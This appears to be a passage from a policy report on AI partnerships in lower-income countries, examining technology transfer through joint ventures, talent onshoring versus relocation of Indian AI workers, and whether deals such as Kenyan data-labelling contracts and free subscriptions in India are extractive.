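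Open weights reveal much more. Engineers can inspect the model, change it and learn by trial and error how to run it cheaply. They still learn little about how it was made, because the weights do not show which data the developer discarded or which experiments failed. Developers sometimes publish some of this information, as DeepSeek has done in its reports, but what they leave out was probably expensive to learn, because they spend heavily on experiments.

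Anyone can download open weights, so little of what a firm learns from them should be credited to a joint venture. Reliance could have hired engineers to work with Llama without giving Meta a 30% stake in their joint venture, REIL. REIL could add regular contact with the people who built Llama, but neither company has said how many Meta engineers will work there, if any.

### Will local engineers see the know-how?

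A joint venture with an AI developer gives local staff access to the product, but gives them access to the process of developing it only if the developer agrees. The developer can sell its model in India while its researchers, training data and experimental results stay in California. A car maker, by contrast, could hardly build cars in China without bringing its designs and production methods into the factory, where Chinese workers saw them every day.

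Developers have a strong reason not to share their training methods. A description of a successful method may fit in a few pages, and a competitor with enough chips could use it at once. By contrast, the know-how that Volkswagen brought to China went into particular cars, which competitors still had to build factories to copy. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced that engineers from their Indian partners will help train their frontier models.

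The evidence about suppliers is also less reassuring than it seems. The most specialised inputs to an AI data centre are chips, which almost always come from abroad. Indian firms can supply buildings, electrical equipment and cooling, and may get better at all three by working for a demanding customer. Tata's HyperVault will probably learn a good deal about building data centres for AI from its contract with OpenAI, which is valuable, but the work would not teach anyone at Tata to build a model.

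Firms that supply data are a more promising case. A developer that wants good medical answers in Swahili needs people who can write examples and judge the model's replies. If the developer explains its standards to a Kenyan firm, the firm could use them in work for other customers, much as the Czech foundry did. If the developer only sends workers short tasks with fixed instructions, they will see too little of the process to learn how it works.

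### Can the firm absorb it and use it alone?

Even a rich and experienced company can fail to learn from its partner. General Motors ran a car plant in California with Toyota from 1984 to 2010. Bai and colleagues recount that General Motors executives tried to introduce Toyota's production system at their other American plants, with little success. The company had access to the system because it owned half the plant, but it had trouble changing how its other factories worked.

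Large Indian firms should be able to learn to use and adapt models easily, because India has plenty of AI researchers and its IT companies already install complicated software for foreign clients. Rwanda has far fewer specialists. A small team in its health ministry could learn to adapt a model for community health workers, but the programme might stop if three or four team members changed employer or emigrated.

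Running a model at scale takes practice on real hardware with real users. Reliance will have both at Jamnagar, and a smaller company could rent chips. But most firms in lower-income countries would struggle to use frontier training methods even if a developer shared them, because they could not pay for the computing power to train even a much less capable model.

A partnership may also end for reasons outside a firm's control, which raises the question of what the firm can still do afterwards. In 2007 the American software company Symantec contributed its security software licences to a joint venture with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The venture ended in 2012, largely because Symantec feared that its ties to Huawei would harm its position with the American government, according to Jiang and colleagues. What Huawei could still use then depended on the licence terms and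 on what its engineers had learned.

A firm's skill in using and adapting models should remain largely useful if it changes supplier. The tests that an Indian bank writes for its customer-service assistant, and the cleaned-up records it uses as examples, will work with any model. Instructions that suit one model may need rewriting for the next, which is tedious but seldom difficult. Skill in running models also transfers, because many developers' models use similar chips and software.

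A simple test of transfer is to ask the local team to replace the developer's model with another company's and bring the product back to the same standard without help. If TCS could rebuild a Claude-based product on a DeepSeek model without waiting for Anthropic's engineers to fix problems, it would have acquired know-how of its own and not mainly a supplier. A contract clause that gives the developer the tests and examples, or forbids work with the developer's competitors, would make the local team's skills much less useful.

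### Is skill in adapting models enough?

Critics have a fair point that AI joint ventures will not teach lower-income countries to build frontier models, but supporters reasonably reply that most of these countries don't need to. Building a frontier model costs billions, and newer models soon compete with it. Adapting an existing model costs far less and may bring most of the practical benefit. A clinic in rural Rwanda gains more from a model that follows national treatment guidelines and works in Kinyarwanda than from the country's ability to train a frontier model. The World Bank advises countries to adopt existing tools and then adapt them, for similar reasons.

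The manufacturing studies give this reply some support. The Chinese car makers that learned from their foreign partners improved engines and fuel economy in ordinary cars, usually cheaper than the partners' models, and gained commercially without reaching the frontier. Javorcik and Spatareanu also argue that local firms find less sophisticated technology easier to absorb, so a partner that holds back its best methods may still teach something useful.

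Adaptation may lose value as models improve. A firm could spend a year adapting a model to Marathi legal documents and then find that the next general model handles them better without adaptation. This has probably happened to many such projects already. Finding out whether the new model is better still takes good tests, reliable local records and people who know the law, and these are likely to stay useful longer than any particular fine-tuned model.

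A second objection is that adapting models may not earn much profit. If many firms can adapt the same models, they will compete with each other and charge little, while the few developers that own the best models can charge more. Low prices would benefit customers but might disappoint an Indian company hoping to become a powerful AI business. Adaptation is most profitable when a firm also has something competitors cannot easily get, such as Reliance's links to thousands of businesses.

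Firms can also learn to adapt models without a joint venture, by experimenting with open-weight models, hiring experienced people or taking courses. A venture adds most when the know-how is hard to write down, such as how to investigate a model's strange mistakes or when to stop trying to fix them. Engineers learn this by working beside someone who has done it before. If so, a modest contract that places five experienced engineers in an Indian office for two years could transfer more know-how than a joint venture with a large budget and no shared team.

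Adaptation therefore seems a realistic and worthwhile aim for most host countries. It counts as technology transfer if the local firm can repeat it with a different model. It does not give the country a say in how developers design their models, and governments should not expect that from such a venture.

### Can a government demand technology in return for market access?

For decades China made foreign companies share technology if they wanted to sell to its people, a policy known as quid pro quo. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) added this policy to an economic model of investment between countries and calculated large gains for China and losses for the countries that invested there. These results come from a simulation, and they apply to a country with unusually strong bargaining power. As they explain in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, multinationals typically accepted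 the terms because the Chinese market was large and potentially lucrative.

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and dropped the joint-venture requirement in many industries. Most foreign investors then chose to own their Chinese businesses outright. Joint ventures with shared capital fell from 43% of foreign direct investment in 1997 to 19% in 2012, while wholly foreign-owned companies rose from 36% to 77%.

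Spillovers from the remaining ventures nevertheless grew. Jiang and colleagues estimate that each one-percentage-point increase in joint ventures' share of an industry's sales raised other Chinese firms' productivity by about 1.5% after 2001, up from 0.9% before. They suggest that clearer rules and better protection of intellectual property made foreign companies more willing to bring in technology. This comparison is weaker evidence than their results for individual partners, because many other things changed in China at the same time, but it still counts against the idea that compulsion is always the best way to get technology.

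WTO members do not all face the same ban on trading market access for technology, although Jiang and colleagues write that WTO rules forbid the practice. China accepted such a ban in its accession protocol. The WTO's agreement on investment measures applies only to trade in goods and mainly restricts requirements such as buying local parts. Its agreement on services, which is more relevant to AI, lets each country list the sectors it will open. In those sectors, a country may not require foreign suppliers to form joint ventures unless it reserved the right to do so in its list, so India's obligations may differ from Kenya's.

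The investment treaty between the United States and Rwanda, in force since 2012, forbids either government from requiring an investor to transfer a particular technology to someone in its territory, except in government purchases. Rwanda could not demand Anthropic's methods as a condition of opening an office in Kigali, but it could ask for technical know-how as part of a contract to supply its hospitals. WTO rules oblige rich countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries, a group that includes Rwanda but not India or Kenya.

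A developer can refuse a government's demand even if the government has the legal right to make it. Car makers wanted factories in China, so the government could set conditions before they built any. AI developers, however, can serve Kenyan customers from data centres abroad. To enforce a joint-venture rule, Kenya would have to block the service, and its own businesses would suffer first. India's much larger market gives it more bargaining power, but Indian firms would also suffer if they lost access to the best models.

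Governments probably have a better chance of obtaining technology when they are the customer. A health ministry could insist that its own engineers work on the project from the start, that the ministry keep all the tests and examples, and that the finished system be able to run on another company's model. A developer could agree to all of this without revealing how it trains its models.

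## Talent: jobs at home or recruitment abroad

Engineers hold much of a developer's know-how, so a host country has good reason to care where they work. "Talent onshoring" can mean two opposite things. An Indian minister may use it to mean creating AI jobs and training in India, while an American official may use it to mean bringing Indian engineers to the United States. Only the first is onshoring from the host country's perspective, so recruiting people to work in the developer's home country is better called talent relocation.

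A developer can create jobs in a lower-income country and also recruit people from there to work abroad. An engineer might join the developer's office in Bengaluru and transfer to San Francisco two years later, so a new job in India sometimes leads to a move abroad.

### The case for jobs at home

The simplest argument for onshoring is the difference in pay. The Indian state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, advertises a median software salary of $12,000 a year, compared with $131,450 in the United States, according to *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief from the European think tank Interface. A developer could pay three times the Indian figure and still spend less than a third of the American one. The engineer would be well off by local standards and pay tax in India.

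Staff also learn on the job, and some leave to start companies. Sachin Bansal and Binny Bansal worked at Amazon's office in Bengaluru before founding Flipkart, an online shop, in 2007. Walmart bought most of it for $16 billion in 2018. Indian courts make it easier to start such companies by generally refusing to enforce contracts that stop former employees from competing. However, Flipkart is an exceptional success, so it is weak evidence of how often an office like Amazon's produces new firms.

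Critics object that a foreign office can take staff from local universities and start-ups without anyone leaving the country. If a developer hires three of a university's eight AI lecturers, students lose those teachers, but emigration statistics don't record the loss. Nearby start-ups must match the developer's salaries or lose their best people.

There is some evidence on how losing skilled staff affects firms, but it comes from emigration. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in the journal Science, describes what happened when Eastern European countries joined the European Union and many graduates left for richer members. Labour costs at home rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, but both effects faded as firms adjusted. A Polish firm presumably suffered much the same loss when an engineer left for a foreign company in Poland as when one moved to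 Berlin.

The harm an office does depends on what its staff would otherwise have done. Hiring ten researchers who were about to leave for California keeps them in India, but hiring ten from the Indian Institutes of Technology leaves the country with the same number of researchers and fewer people to train the next ones. A developer could reduce the damage by letting its researchers teach one day a week or by paying for doctoral places.

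### The case against relocation, and the reply

When an engineer emigrates, the home country loses the engineer's skills and the taxes on a high salary, and it has often paid for the degree. The research review *The brain drain from developing countries* traces this argument to early studies, which also raised concerns about weaker public services. Batista and colleagues report that a third of doctors trained in Ghana have emigrated, as have 62 of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exams for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

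Defenders of relocation reply, first, that emigrants' welfare counts too. Emigrants often more than double their incomes by moving. Whether India gains from relocation therefore depends partly on whether Indians living in California are counted.

Emigrants also send money home. An engineer who earned the American median and sent back a tenth of it would send about $13,000 a year, more than the median software salary in India. That money goes to the engineer's family, so the government that paid for the degree receives at most a little of it, through taxes on what the family buys.

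Some emigrants return with new skills. According to research that Batista and colleagues cite, when an African scientist trained in the United States comes home, colleagues who never left publish 12% more. At a large American company's Indian operation, employees filed more US patents if the personnel department happened to assign them to a returnee manager. But a survey of top academic achievers from Ghana and four Pacific countries found that they very rarely helped businesses at home, whether or not they had emigrated. Indian IT workers abroad did much more, by investing in new firms and finding them customers. AI researchers who emigrate could resemble either group.

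The last reply is that the chance to emigrate persuades more people to train. Many of them then stay, because they change their minds or can't get a visa. The resulting increase in skills, which economists call "brain gain", can outweigh the brain drain, but only if enough extra people train.

### How many more people must train

Suppose a country trains N people a year, and a share p of the people it trains starts to leave. Only N(1 − p) will then stay. To keep N, the country must train N/(1 − p), a proportional increase of p/(1 − p).

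If 30% of trainees leave, a country must train 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, more people to keep the same number at home. A country that used to train 1,000 people and keep them all would have to train about 1,429, of whom 429 would emigrate. To break even, the country needs one extra trainee for each emigrant. Return migration lowers this requirement, as the last column shows.

| Share who leave | Extra trainees needed if nobody returns | Extra trainees needed if a third of emigrants return |
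| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 7% |
| 30% | 43% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% | 233% | 88% |

The more skilled people emigrate, the more a country has to train to replace them, and the number rises steeply with the share who leave. This is a problem for small, poor countries, where skilled people tend to leave at higher rates. India might manage to produce 11% more computing graduates in a couple of years, but a country that loses 70% of its AI specialists would have to more than triple the number it trains.

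The formula also treats all trainees as equal. If the best leave and weaker students replace them, the country can have as many trained people as before and still lose skill. Someone also has to pay for the additional training places. A developer can recruit a researcher in a month, but training a replacement through a doctorate takes years.

### Filipino nurses and Indian programmers

In two well-studied cases, training rose by far more than the break-even amount. In one, the United States gave out many more visas to foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006. Batista and colleagues report that nine new nurses qualified in the Philippines for each additional one who moved abroad. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, like those for Chinese joint ventures. In the raw totals, 26,835 nurses left for the United States and 113,775 qualified, a ratio of about four to one. Those totals leave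 out nurses who went to other countries, so they overstate how many stayed. Private colleges supplied many of the new training places, and a country without such colleges could not have responded as quickly.

The Indian case is closer to AI. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) studies the H-1B, the main visa American companies use to hire foreign programmers. Congress limits the number of new H-1Bs and has changed the limit several times, for reasons that had little to do with any particular part of India. Khanna and Morales could therefore compare regions and occupations that already had many migrants in the United States in 1990 with those that had few. When migrants' total American earnings in an occupation rose by 1%, the number of people doing that work in their home region rose by about 0.56%. If emigration had simply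 removed workers, the number would have fallen. Most of the increase came from people under 40.

They then built a model of both economies to calculate what would have happened by 2010 if the United States had admitted half as many Indians on H-1Bs each year from 1995. The table shows how much higher or lower the results were with actual migration than in this scenario, first in their main model and then with one part of it removed.

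| Version of the model | Output of India's IT industry | Welfare of people in India |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | +25% | +0.066% |
| Indians cannot change occupation in response | −10% | −0.053% |
| Migrants never return | +12% | +0.037% |
| Programmers do not make the wider industry more innovative | +15% | −0.064% |

In the main model, the additional visas increased the number of computer scientists by about 260,000 in the United States and by 513,000, or 42%, in India. Roughly three people in India entered the field for each one who emigrated. Without retraining, India would have had about 10% fewer computer scientists, so the result depends heavily on students and workers deciding to move into the field.

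The average gain was tiny, and computer scientists in India earned about 12% less than they would have with fewer visas, because so many people joined the profession. If their work did not lead to innovation, India would have been better off with some of them in other jobs.

These studies are good evidence that emigration need not reduce a country's stock of skills, though they are weaker evidence about frontier AI. Indian colleges could add programming courses fairly cheaply, but a future AI researcher needs an experienced supervisor and expensive computing time. The H-1B programme also offered tens of thousands of places a year, whereas a developer that relocates twenty Kenyan researchers will hardly change what Kenyan students choose to study.

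Batista and colleagues warn that most of the research covers large middle-income countries, and that results may be worse where people have fewer chances to train. Khanna also co-wrote the review, so its favourable account of the Indian study is not an independent check. The review cites a study of 53 African countries in which higher emigration of doctors and nurses did not substantially reduce the number at home. That is reassuring about medicine, but it may not apply to AI, because African countries have long-established medical schools and many have only a few AI specialists.

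### Where AI specialists work now

India still loses more AI talent than it gains. In 2025 its net outflow was the largest of any country in the data behind Stanford's AI Index, and more than twice Canada's, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026). But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year.

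Interface used online profiles of more than 1.6 million technical AI workers and took the country of their first degree as their country of origin. Between 2024 and September 2025, the share of America's AI workforce that trained in India rose from 15.6% to 19.0%. This rise is compatible with fewer arrivals, because the share covers everyone already working in America and the proportion who trained in China was falling in several major destinations. Interface also counts many software and data workers, whereas ThePrint's figures cover a narrower group of researchers and inventors.

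Bengaluru has over 207,000 AI professionals by Interface's count, more than twice as many as any American city. India has more software and data specialists than the United States, but fewer AI researchers and engineers. Developers will therefore find it easier to hire people in India to build products than to design new models.

Much less is known about Africa. Interface left out countries with fewer than 1,000 AI professionals in its data, which presumably excludes many African ones. Stanford HAI found that researchers in sub-Saharan Africa contributed to 0.83% of the world's AI publications in 2024, compared with 8.25% for South Asia, although 37% of publications had no known location. This measure counts people where they work, so a Kenyan at Google in California adds to the American total, and the figures don't show how many researchers Africa trained and lost.

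### The American visa payment

On 19 September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad. Over the next eight months, employers filed 91.2% fewer petitions for such workers than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%*. Infosys cut its entries in the annual visa lottery from 8,886 to 759, and TCS from 5,955 to 284. Microsoft made a much smaller cut, from 3,640 to 2,481.

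The total number of visas may have changed little. Singh, in *$100,000 H-1B fee had little impact on visa numbers*, reports this argument from John Miano of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration. The main quota is still 85,000 a year, and more than enough applicants to fill it already live in the United States and are exempt from the payment. David Bier of the Cato Institute, which favours more immigration, replied that giving these people visas brings in no new workers. Both can be right, because the number of visas can stay the same while fewer workers arrive from abroad. Bier also expected fewer visas for universities and research institutes, which are outside the quota.

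Indian AI researchers have usually reached frontier developers through American universities. The $100,000 H-1B fee does not apply when a graduate finishes a doctorate at Stanford and joins OpenAI, so it fell mainly on IT-services firms that send staff from India. A frontier developer could also afford the fee for someone it badly wanted. Only 85 employers of any kind had paid it by mid-February 2026, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s $100K H1B fee backfires with $20M loss*.

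The payment also came too late to explain most of the fall in AI researchers moving to America in 2025, because it applied only from late September. Trump extended it to September 2027, but a California court blocked it on 30 September 2026, as a Massachusetts court had done in June. According to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), employers did not have to pay after the ruling, but the government intends to collect the money if it regains the right to. The government has separately proposed a $103,265 fee for visas within the quota.

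Some work is moving to India instead. Prothom Alo's *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large H-1B users expanding there. The consulting firm BCG found that most technical workers who move to India come from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and its *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) interprets this as Indians coming home.

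Khanna and Morales's results suggest that fewer students may eventually choose computing if they no longer expect to move to America. This effect is probably weaker than in the 1990s, because India now has a large IT industry that students have other reasons to join.

### What developers' Indian offices do

Researchers run experiments that may change the next model, applied engineers use an existing model to build products, and sales staff find customers for those products. A country that hopes to develop its own AI researchers needs the research jobs most.

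Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026. The company said the office would hire local people for "a wide array of roles" and help businesses design and build products with its Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). Its head, Irina Ghose, previously ran Microsoft's Indian business, and the office appears to do mostly sales and applied engineering. Anthropic is also working with Karya, an Indian data company, and others on tests of how well Claude handles farming and legal questions in Indian languages. Designing such tests is closer to research, and Anthropic intends to publish them, so Indian developers could also use them on competing models.

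On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced what it calls an applied frontier AI lab in India, which should start work in early 2027. Its engineers will use existing Claude models on problems that Indian public bodies and non-profits have chosen. The lab will not train new models. An early project might improve websites for paying property tax, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services*. Anthropic will hire the lab's engineers locally in Bengaluru and Delhi, and it already advertises jobs in India, including "Applied AI Architect" (CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes Early 2027 Launch for India AI Lab*).

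The lab will begin with only a few engineers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals*. That is too few to deplete the talent in a city with 207,000 AI professionals or to persuade many students to study AI. The lab's value will depend on whether the institutions' own staff learn to maintain and extend what the engineers build. If they do, a team of five could noticeably improve public services.

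OpenAI's presence in India also appears to be mainly commercial. It announced a New Delhi office in August 2025 and offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru in February 2026. Its early job advertisements in India included some for account directors, who manage sales to large customers.

Developers can choose to do research in lower-income countries, as Google did when it opened AI research labs in Bengaluru, India, and Accra, Ghana, in 2019. Moustapha Cissé, who led the Accra lab, also founded a master's programme in machine intelligence in Rwanda and later a health-technology company in Senegal. Few researchers will do as much, but a sales office probably would not have attracted someone like Cissé.

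### What training promises are worth

Training figures are usually much larger than hiring figures. Anthropic certified close to 5,000 people through its Indian partner network in August 2026 alone. A certificate may help its holder get a better job, but it doesn't create a new one. Many certificate holders presumably already work for the partner companies, so the training could add no jobs.

These courses also benefit the developer, because people who know Claude are more likely to recommend it. That is a reason to refuse them only if they mostly cover one product's menus and teach little that would carry over to another supplier's model.

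Advanced training takes longer and costs more than certification. The Indian government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, includes training for 500 doctoral candidates, a tenth of the number of people Anthropic's partners certified in a month. A developer that paid for another 100 doctorates would add a fifth to the programme's total, and some of the graduates would go on to teach.

A host government could ask for promises it can check. The contract might state how many research, engineering and sales jobs the developer will create, and how many will still exist after three years. The developer could also report where its recruits worked before and how many have since transferred abroad. Without this information, the government cannot tell whether an office keeps researchers in the country or hires them from local universities and then transfers them abroad. Data-labelling jobs need a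 separate count, since they are often short-term and can make a hiring total look much better than it is.

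## Extraction: who gets the value and who carries the risk

Critics call a deal extractive when the country gets an unfairly small share of the value, even if it gains jobs and skills. Money going abroad does not prove extraction, because every import sends money abroad. The dispute is about what a fair share would have been, and people on both sides often argue without saying what they think that share is.

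### How a deal can help both sides and still be unfair

In 1903 an English court heard a case in which a tug captain had demanded £1,000 for a rope from the master of a ship in danger. The master agreed, and was better off paying than losing the ship. The court nevertheless set the agreement aside and allowed the tug £200.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when they agree to the deal and gain from it. He measured unfairness against the price that informed buyers and sellers would reach in a competitive market. If several tugs had wanted the work, the tug's captain could not have asked for £1,000.

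Suppose an AI venture creates 100 units of value that neither side could create alone, and the host country gets 5 of them. Both sides gain, but by Wertheimer's test the host's share is unfair if competition between developers would have given the host 30. The share is fair if competition would also have given it 5.

Critics of Wertheimer object that when thousands of unemployed people want the same hundred jobs, the competitive wage may be too low to live on, yet paying it would still pass his test. Ruth Sample, in *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003), argues that profiting from people's need can fail to respect them whatever the market price is. Hillel Steiner asks whether an earlier violation of someone's rights produced the low price. For Steiner, it would matter whether colonial rule is part of the reason Kenyan workers have so few alternatives.

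Philosophers have not settled this, but most of them would want to know the same facts about a deal:

- whether the host is better off than it would be without the deal
- whether a competing company would have offered better terms for the same thing
- whether pay and conditions fall below a decent minimum
- who loses money if the project fails

A deal is bad on any of these accounts if it leaves the host worse off than no deal would. Even if the host gains, the deal can still be extraction if its terms are much worse than competition would have produced or fall below the minimum. The minimum is the more controversial standard because people disagree about where to set it.

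### The argument, and where it can fail

The case that AI ventures are extractive has four premises:

1. The country supplies something valuable.
2. It gets a small share of the value that results.
3. The share is small because the country's outside option, the best it can do if the deal fails, is poor.
4. It is unfair to take advantage of that.

What a country supplies to a developer is worth much more than the sum of what individuals could charge for their own part of it. The developer can easily replace one Marathi conversation or one hour of labelling, but not all the Marathi speakers in India. Yet individuals are usually the ones who agree to the terms.

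The local share of the value can look smaller than it is if it is measured from company accounts, which record what customers pay but not what they gain. If a clinic pays $1,000 for an AI service that saves it $10,000 in staff time, most of the value stays in the clinic, even if all the revenue goes to California. The developer has also paid for the research, chips and failed experiments behind the model, so an equal split is not obviously fair.

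A share can also be small for reasons other than a poor outside option, such as strong competition between local firms. Some hosts have good alternatives. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest that India's huge market may let it demand access to frontier technology on its own terms, though they warn that what rich countries call sharing may reproduce dependency. Even Rwanda can choose between several competing developers.

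Defenders of these deals also argue that it can't be wrong to offer people something better than what they have. An American developer has no duty to hire anyone in Nairobi. If it hires nobody, the workers are worse off, yet nobody accuses it of exploiting them. This argument relies on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, which holds that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if it benefits both sides, both consent and it harms no one else. Matt Zwolinski has used this reasoning to defend sweatshop jobs and high prices after disasters.

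One reply to the non-worseness claim is that some duties begin only when a deal does. A builder is free not to hire a roofer, but a builder who does hire one must provide a safe ladder. A second reply is that the claim compares the actual deal only with no deal, when a fairer deal may have been possible. This second reply depends on how much the developer would have paid. If it would have accepted a higher price, the workers could have had more, but if it would have gone elsewhere, they would have lost their jobs by insisting on one.

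The non-worseness claim is therefore a good reason not to ban such deals, but it doesn't mean a government should accept the first offer. To work out how much more it could ask for, the government needs to know what the developer earns.

### Fees, profits and who gets what

A developer's share of a joint venture's profit can understate how much of the venture's revenue it receives. In a hypothetical venture, an Indian firm owns 70% and a developer owns 30%. The venture has revenue of 100, pays the developer 40 in fees for using its model, and spends 50 on everything else, leaving a profit of 10. The developer receives 43, made up of the fees and its 3 of the profit, and the Indian firm receives 7.

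| Payment | Amount | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model fees | 40 | Developer |
| Other costs | 50 | Staff, landlords, power companies and other suppliers |
| Profit on 70% of the shares | 7 | Indian firm |
| Profit on 30% of the shares | 3 | Developer |

The developer receives 43 and the majority owner receives 7, but the developer's fees are not all profit. It has to pay for the computers that run the model and the engineers who support it. If these cost 30, the developer earns 10 on the fees and 13 in total. If they cost 38, it earns 5 in total, less than the Indian firm. The developer must also recover what it spent on developing the model. Accountants could reasonably charge much of that spending to the venture, or none of it on the grounds that the developer would have done the research anyway.

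The Indian firm may also earn more than 7. If it rents the venture a data centre for 20 of the 50 in other costs, it receives 27, some of which is profit. The country's share differs from the firm's. If 35 of that 50 goes to people and companies in India and 15 pays for imports, India keeps 42 of the 100, before any tax.

The fee matters more to the developer than the profit does. Each time the fee rises by 1, the developer gains 1 and its share of the profit falls by 0.30, while the Indian firm loses 0.70. At a fee of 50 there is no profit left, so the developer gets 50 and the Indian firm gets nothing. Negotiating for 70% of the shares therefore gives a firm very little protection if the developer sets the fee.

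The best check is what an unconnected customer pays for the same use of the same model. If that customer would pay 25, then 15 of the 40 is profit that the developer takes before it shares the rest. At a fee of 25, the venture would make a profit of 25, and the Indian firm would get 17.5 of it. Reliance has not published the fees in its venture with Meta, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

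The same figure matters to tax authorities, because companies pay tax on profit and can deduct fees. In *From blooms to bytes*, Okoth applies this to Kenya, where the corporate tax rate is 30%. In the United Arab Emirates it has ranged from 0% to 9%. An Emirati company could move profit home by charging its Kenyan business for services, royalties or interest, and the two countries' tax treaty often lowers the Kenyan tax on such payments. Kenya would lose up to 3 in tax for every 10 of profit moved. Okoth, who campaigns on tax and labour rights, is warning about what could happen with a planned data centre. It has not been built, so there are no profits to shift yet.

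### Data labelling in Kenya

The best-known accusation of extraction in AI concerns work that ended in February 2022, well before the current partnerships. OpenAI wanted to train a filter to stop its chatbot from producing abusive text, which required many examples read and labelled by people. It hired Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi, to label them. Perrigo (2023) revealed the arrangement in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. The workers read descriptions of murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children.

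OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour, according to the Kenyan news site Business Today. Quartz puts the workers' pay at $1.32 to $2 an hour. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama ended the work eight months early because it was traumatic, and quotes a worker who called it torture. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support.

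At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 would pay for 16,000 hours of work. The workers would take home $21,000 to $32,000 of that money, or 11% to 16%. Sama had to pay managers, rent, taxes and counsellors out of the rest, so only part of it was profit. Both companies were headquartered in San Francisco, and some of the money may never have reached Kenya.

The workers had poor alternatives. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three-quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where half the people had no job. The work probably left many of them better off, at least financially. The pay might also pass Wertheimer's test, since a competitive wage is low where so many people need jobs.

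The case for calling it exploitation is still fairly strong, because better terms would have cost little. Doubling everyone's take-home pay would have added at most $32,000, or 16% of the contracts' value. It is hard to believe OpenAI would have given up the filter over that. The working conditions are a more serious complaint than the division of the money, because higher pay would not have made the material less disturbing.

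Sama also employed moderators to check what users posted on Facebook. One of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions in May 2022, and 43 other moderators brought a case in March 2023, according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.

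Progress since then has been slow. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026. In October, a case by 184 former moderators against Meta, Sama and a later contractor, Majorel, was before the same court, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). They allege forced labour, unfair dismissal and attempts to break up their union. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 are claiming 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). The Court of Appeal's ruling established that moderators can sue Meta in Kenya but did not decide whether their allegations are true.

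Kenya's government has tried to protect the outsourcing industry. In December 2024, President William Ruto said that Sama had asked for help and that "we have changed the law", but Parliament had not yet passed the bill. The National Assembly passed it on 19 August 2026, and in late September the bill was waiting for Ruto's signature. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) explains that the bill would make the contractor liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. In effect, it would free Meta and other foreign clients from liability.

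If the law makes only the contractor liable and the contractor has no money, workers can win their case and still get very little. In April 2026 the contractor Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because it had lost a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) that the company was selling its assets and closing.

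The lawsuits that Sama blames for its collapse were probably one cause among several, though defenders of outsourcing may conclude that the workers' demands destroyed their own jobs. Sama had already lost its contract with Meta, and WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes an industry with shorter contracts, shrinking margins and more automation. A firm that depends so heavily on one client carries most of the risk if the client leaves and passes much of that risk to its staff.

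Workers have responded by organising. Fairwork (2025), a research project at Oxford, found that grassroots groups of Kenyan data workers were gaining strength with help from foreign campaigners. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the African Content Moderators Union has helped trace data work from 39 African countries to contractors mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe. Only four were in Africa. A union gives workers more bargaining power, but with 39 countries supplying the same labour, a client that dislikes Kenyan terms can try another country.

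### Free subscriptions in India

In India, AI companies have been giving their products away. In July 2025 the phone company Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service. In October Google and Reliance's Jio began offering 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which they valued at 35,100 rupees (about $400) per person, starting with customers aged 18 to 25. From November OpenAI gave anyone in India who signed up a free year of ChatGPT Go, which normally cost 399 rupees a month.

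In return, the companies get users and often data. OpenAI and Google may use consumers' conversations to improve their models unless the user opts out, which most people presumably never do. These conversations show how Indians ask about school exams, crops or illnesses, often in a mixture of languages.

For an individual user this seems a good bargain. Few people were willing to pay the subscription's list price, so it is worth less than that to most of them, but it costs them no money. They also have many alternatives, including free versions of the same products and open-weight models. Companies that compete by cutting their prices to zero roughly meet Wertheimer's test. Unlike a country whose ore has been mined, the user can still use whatever was in the conversation after the developer has copied it.

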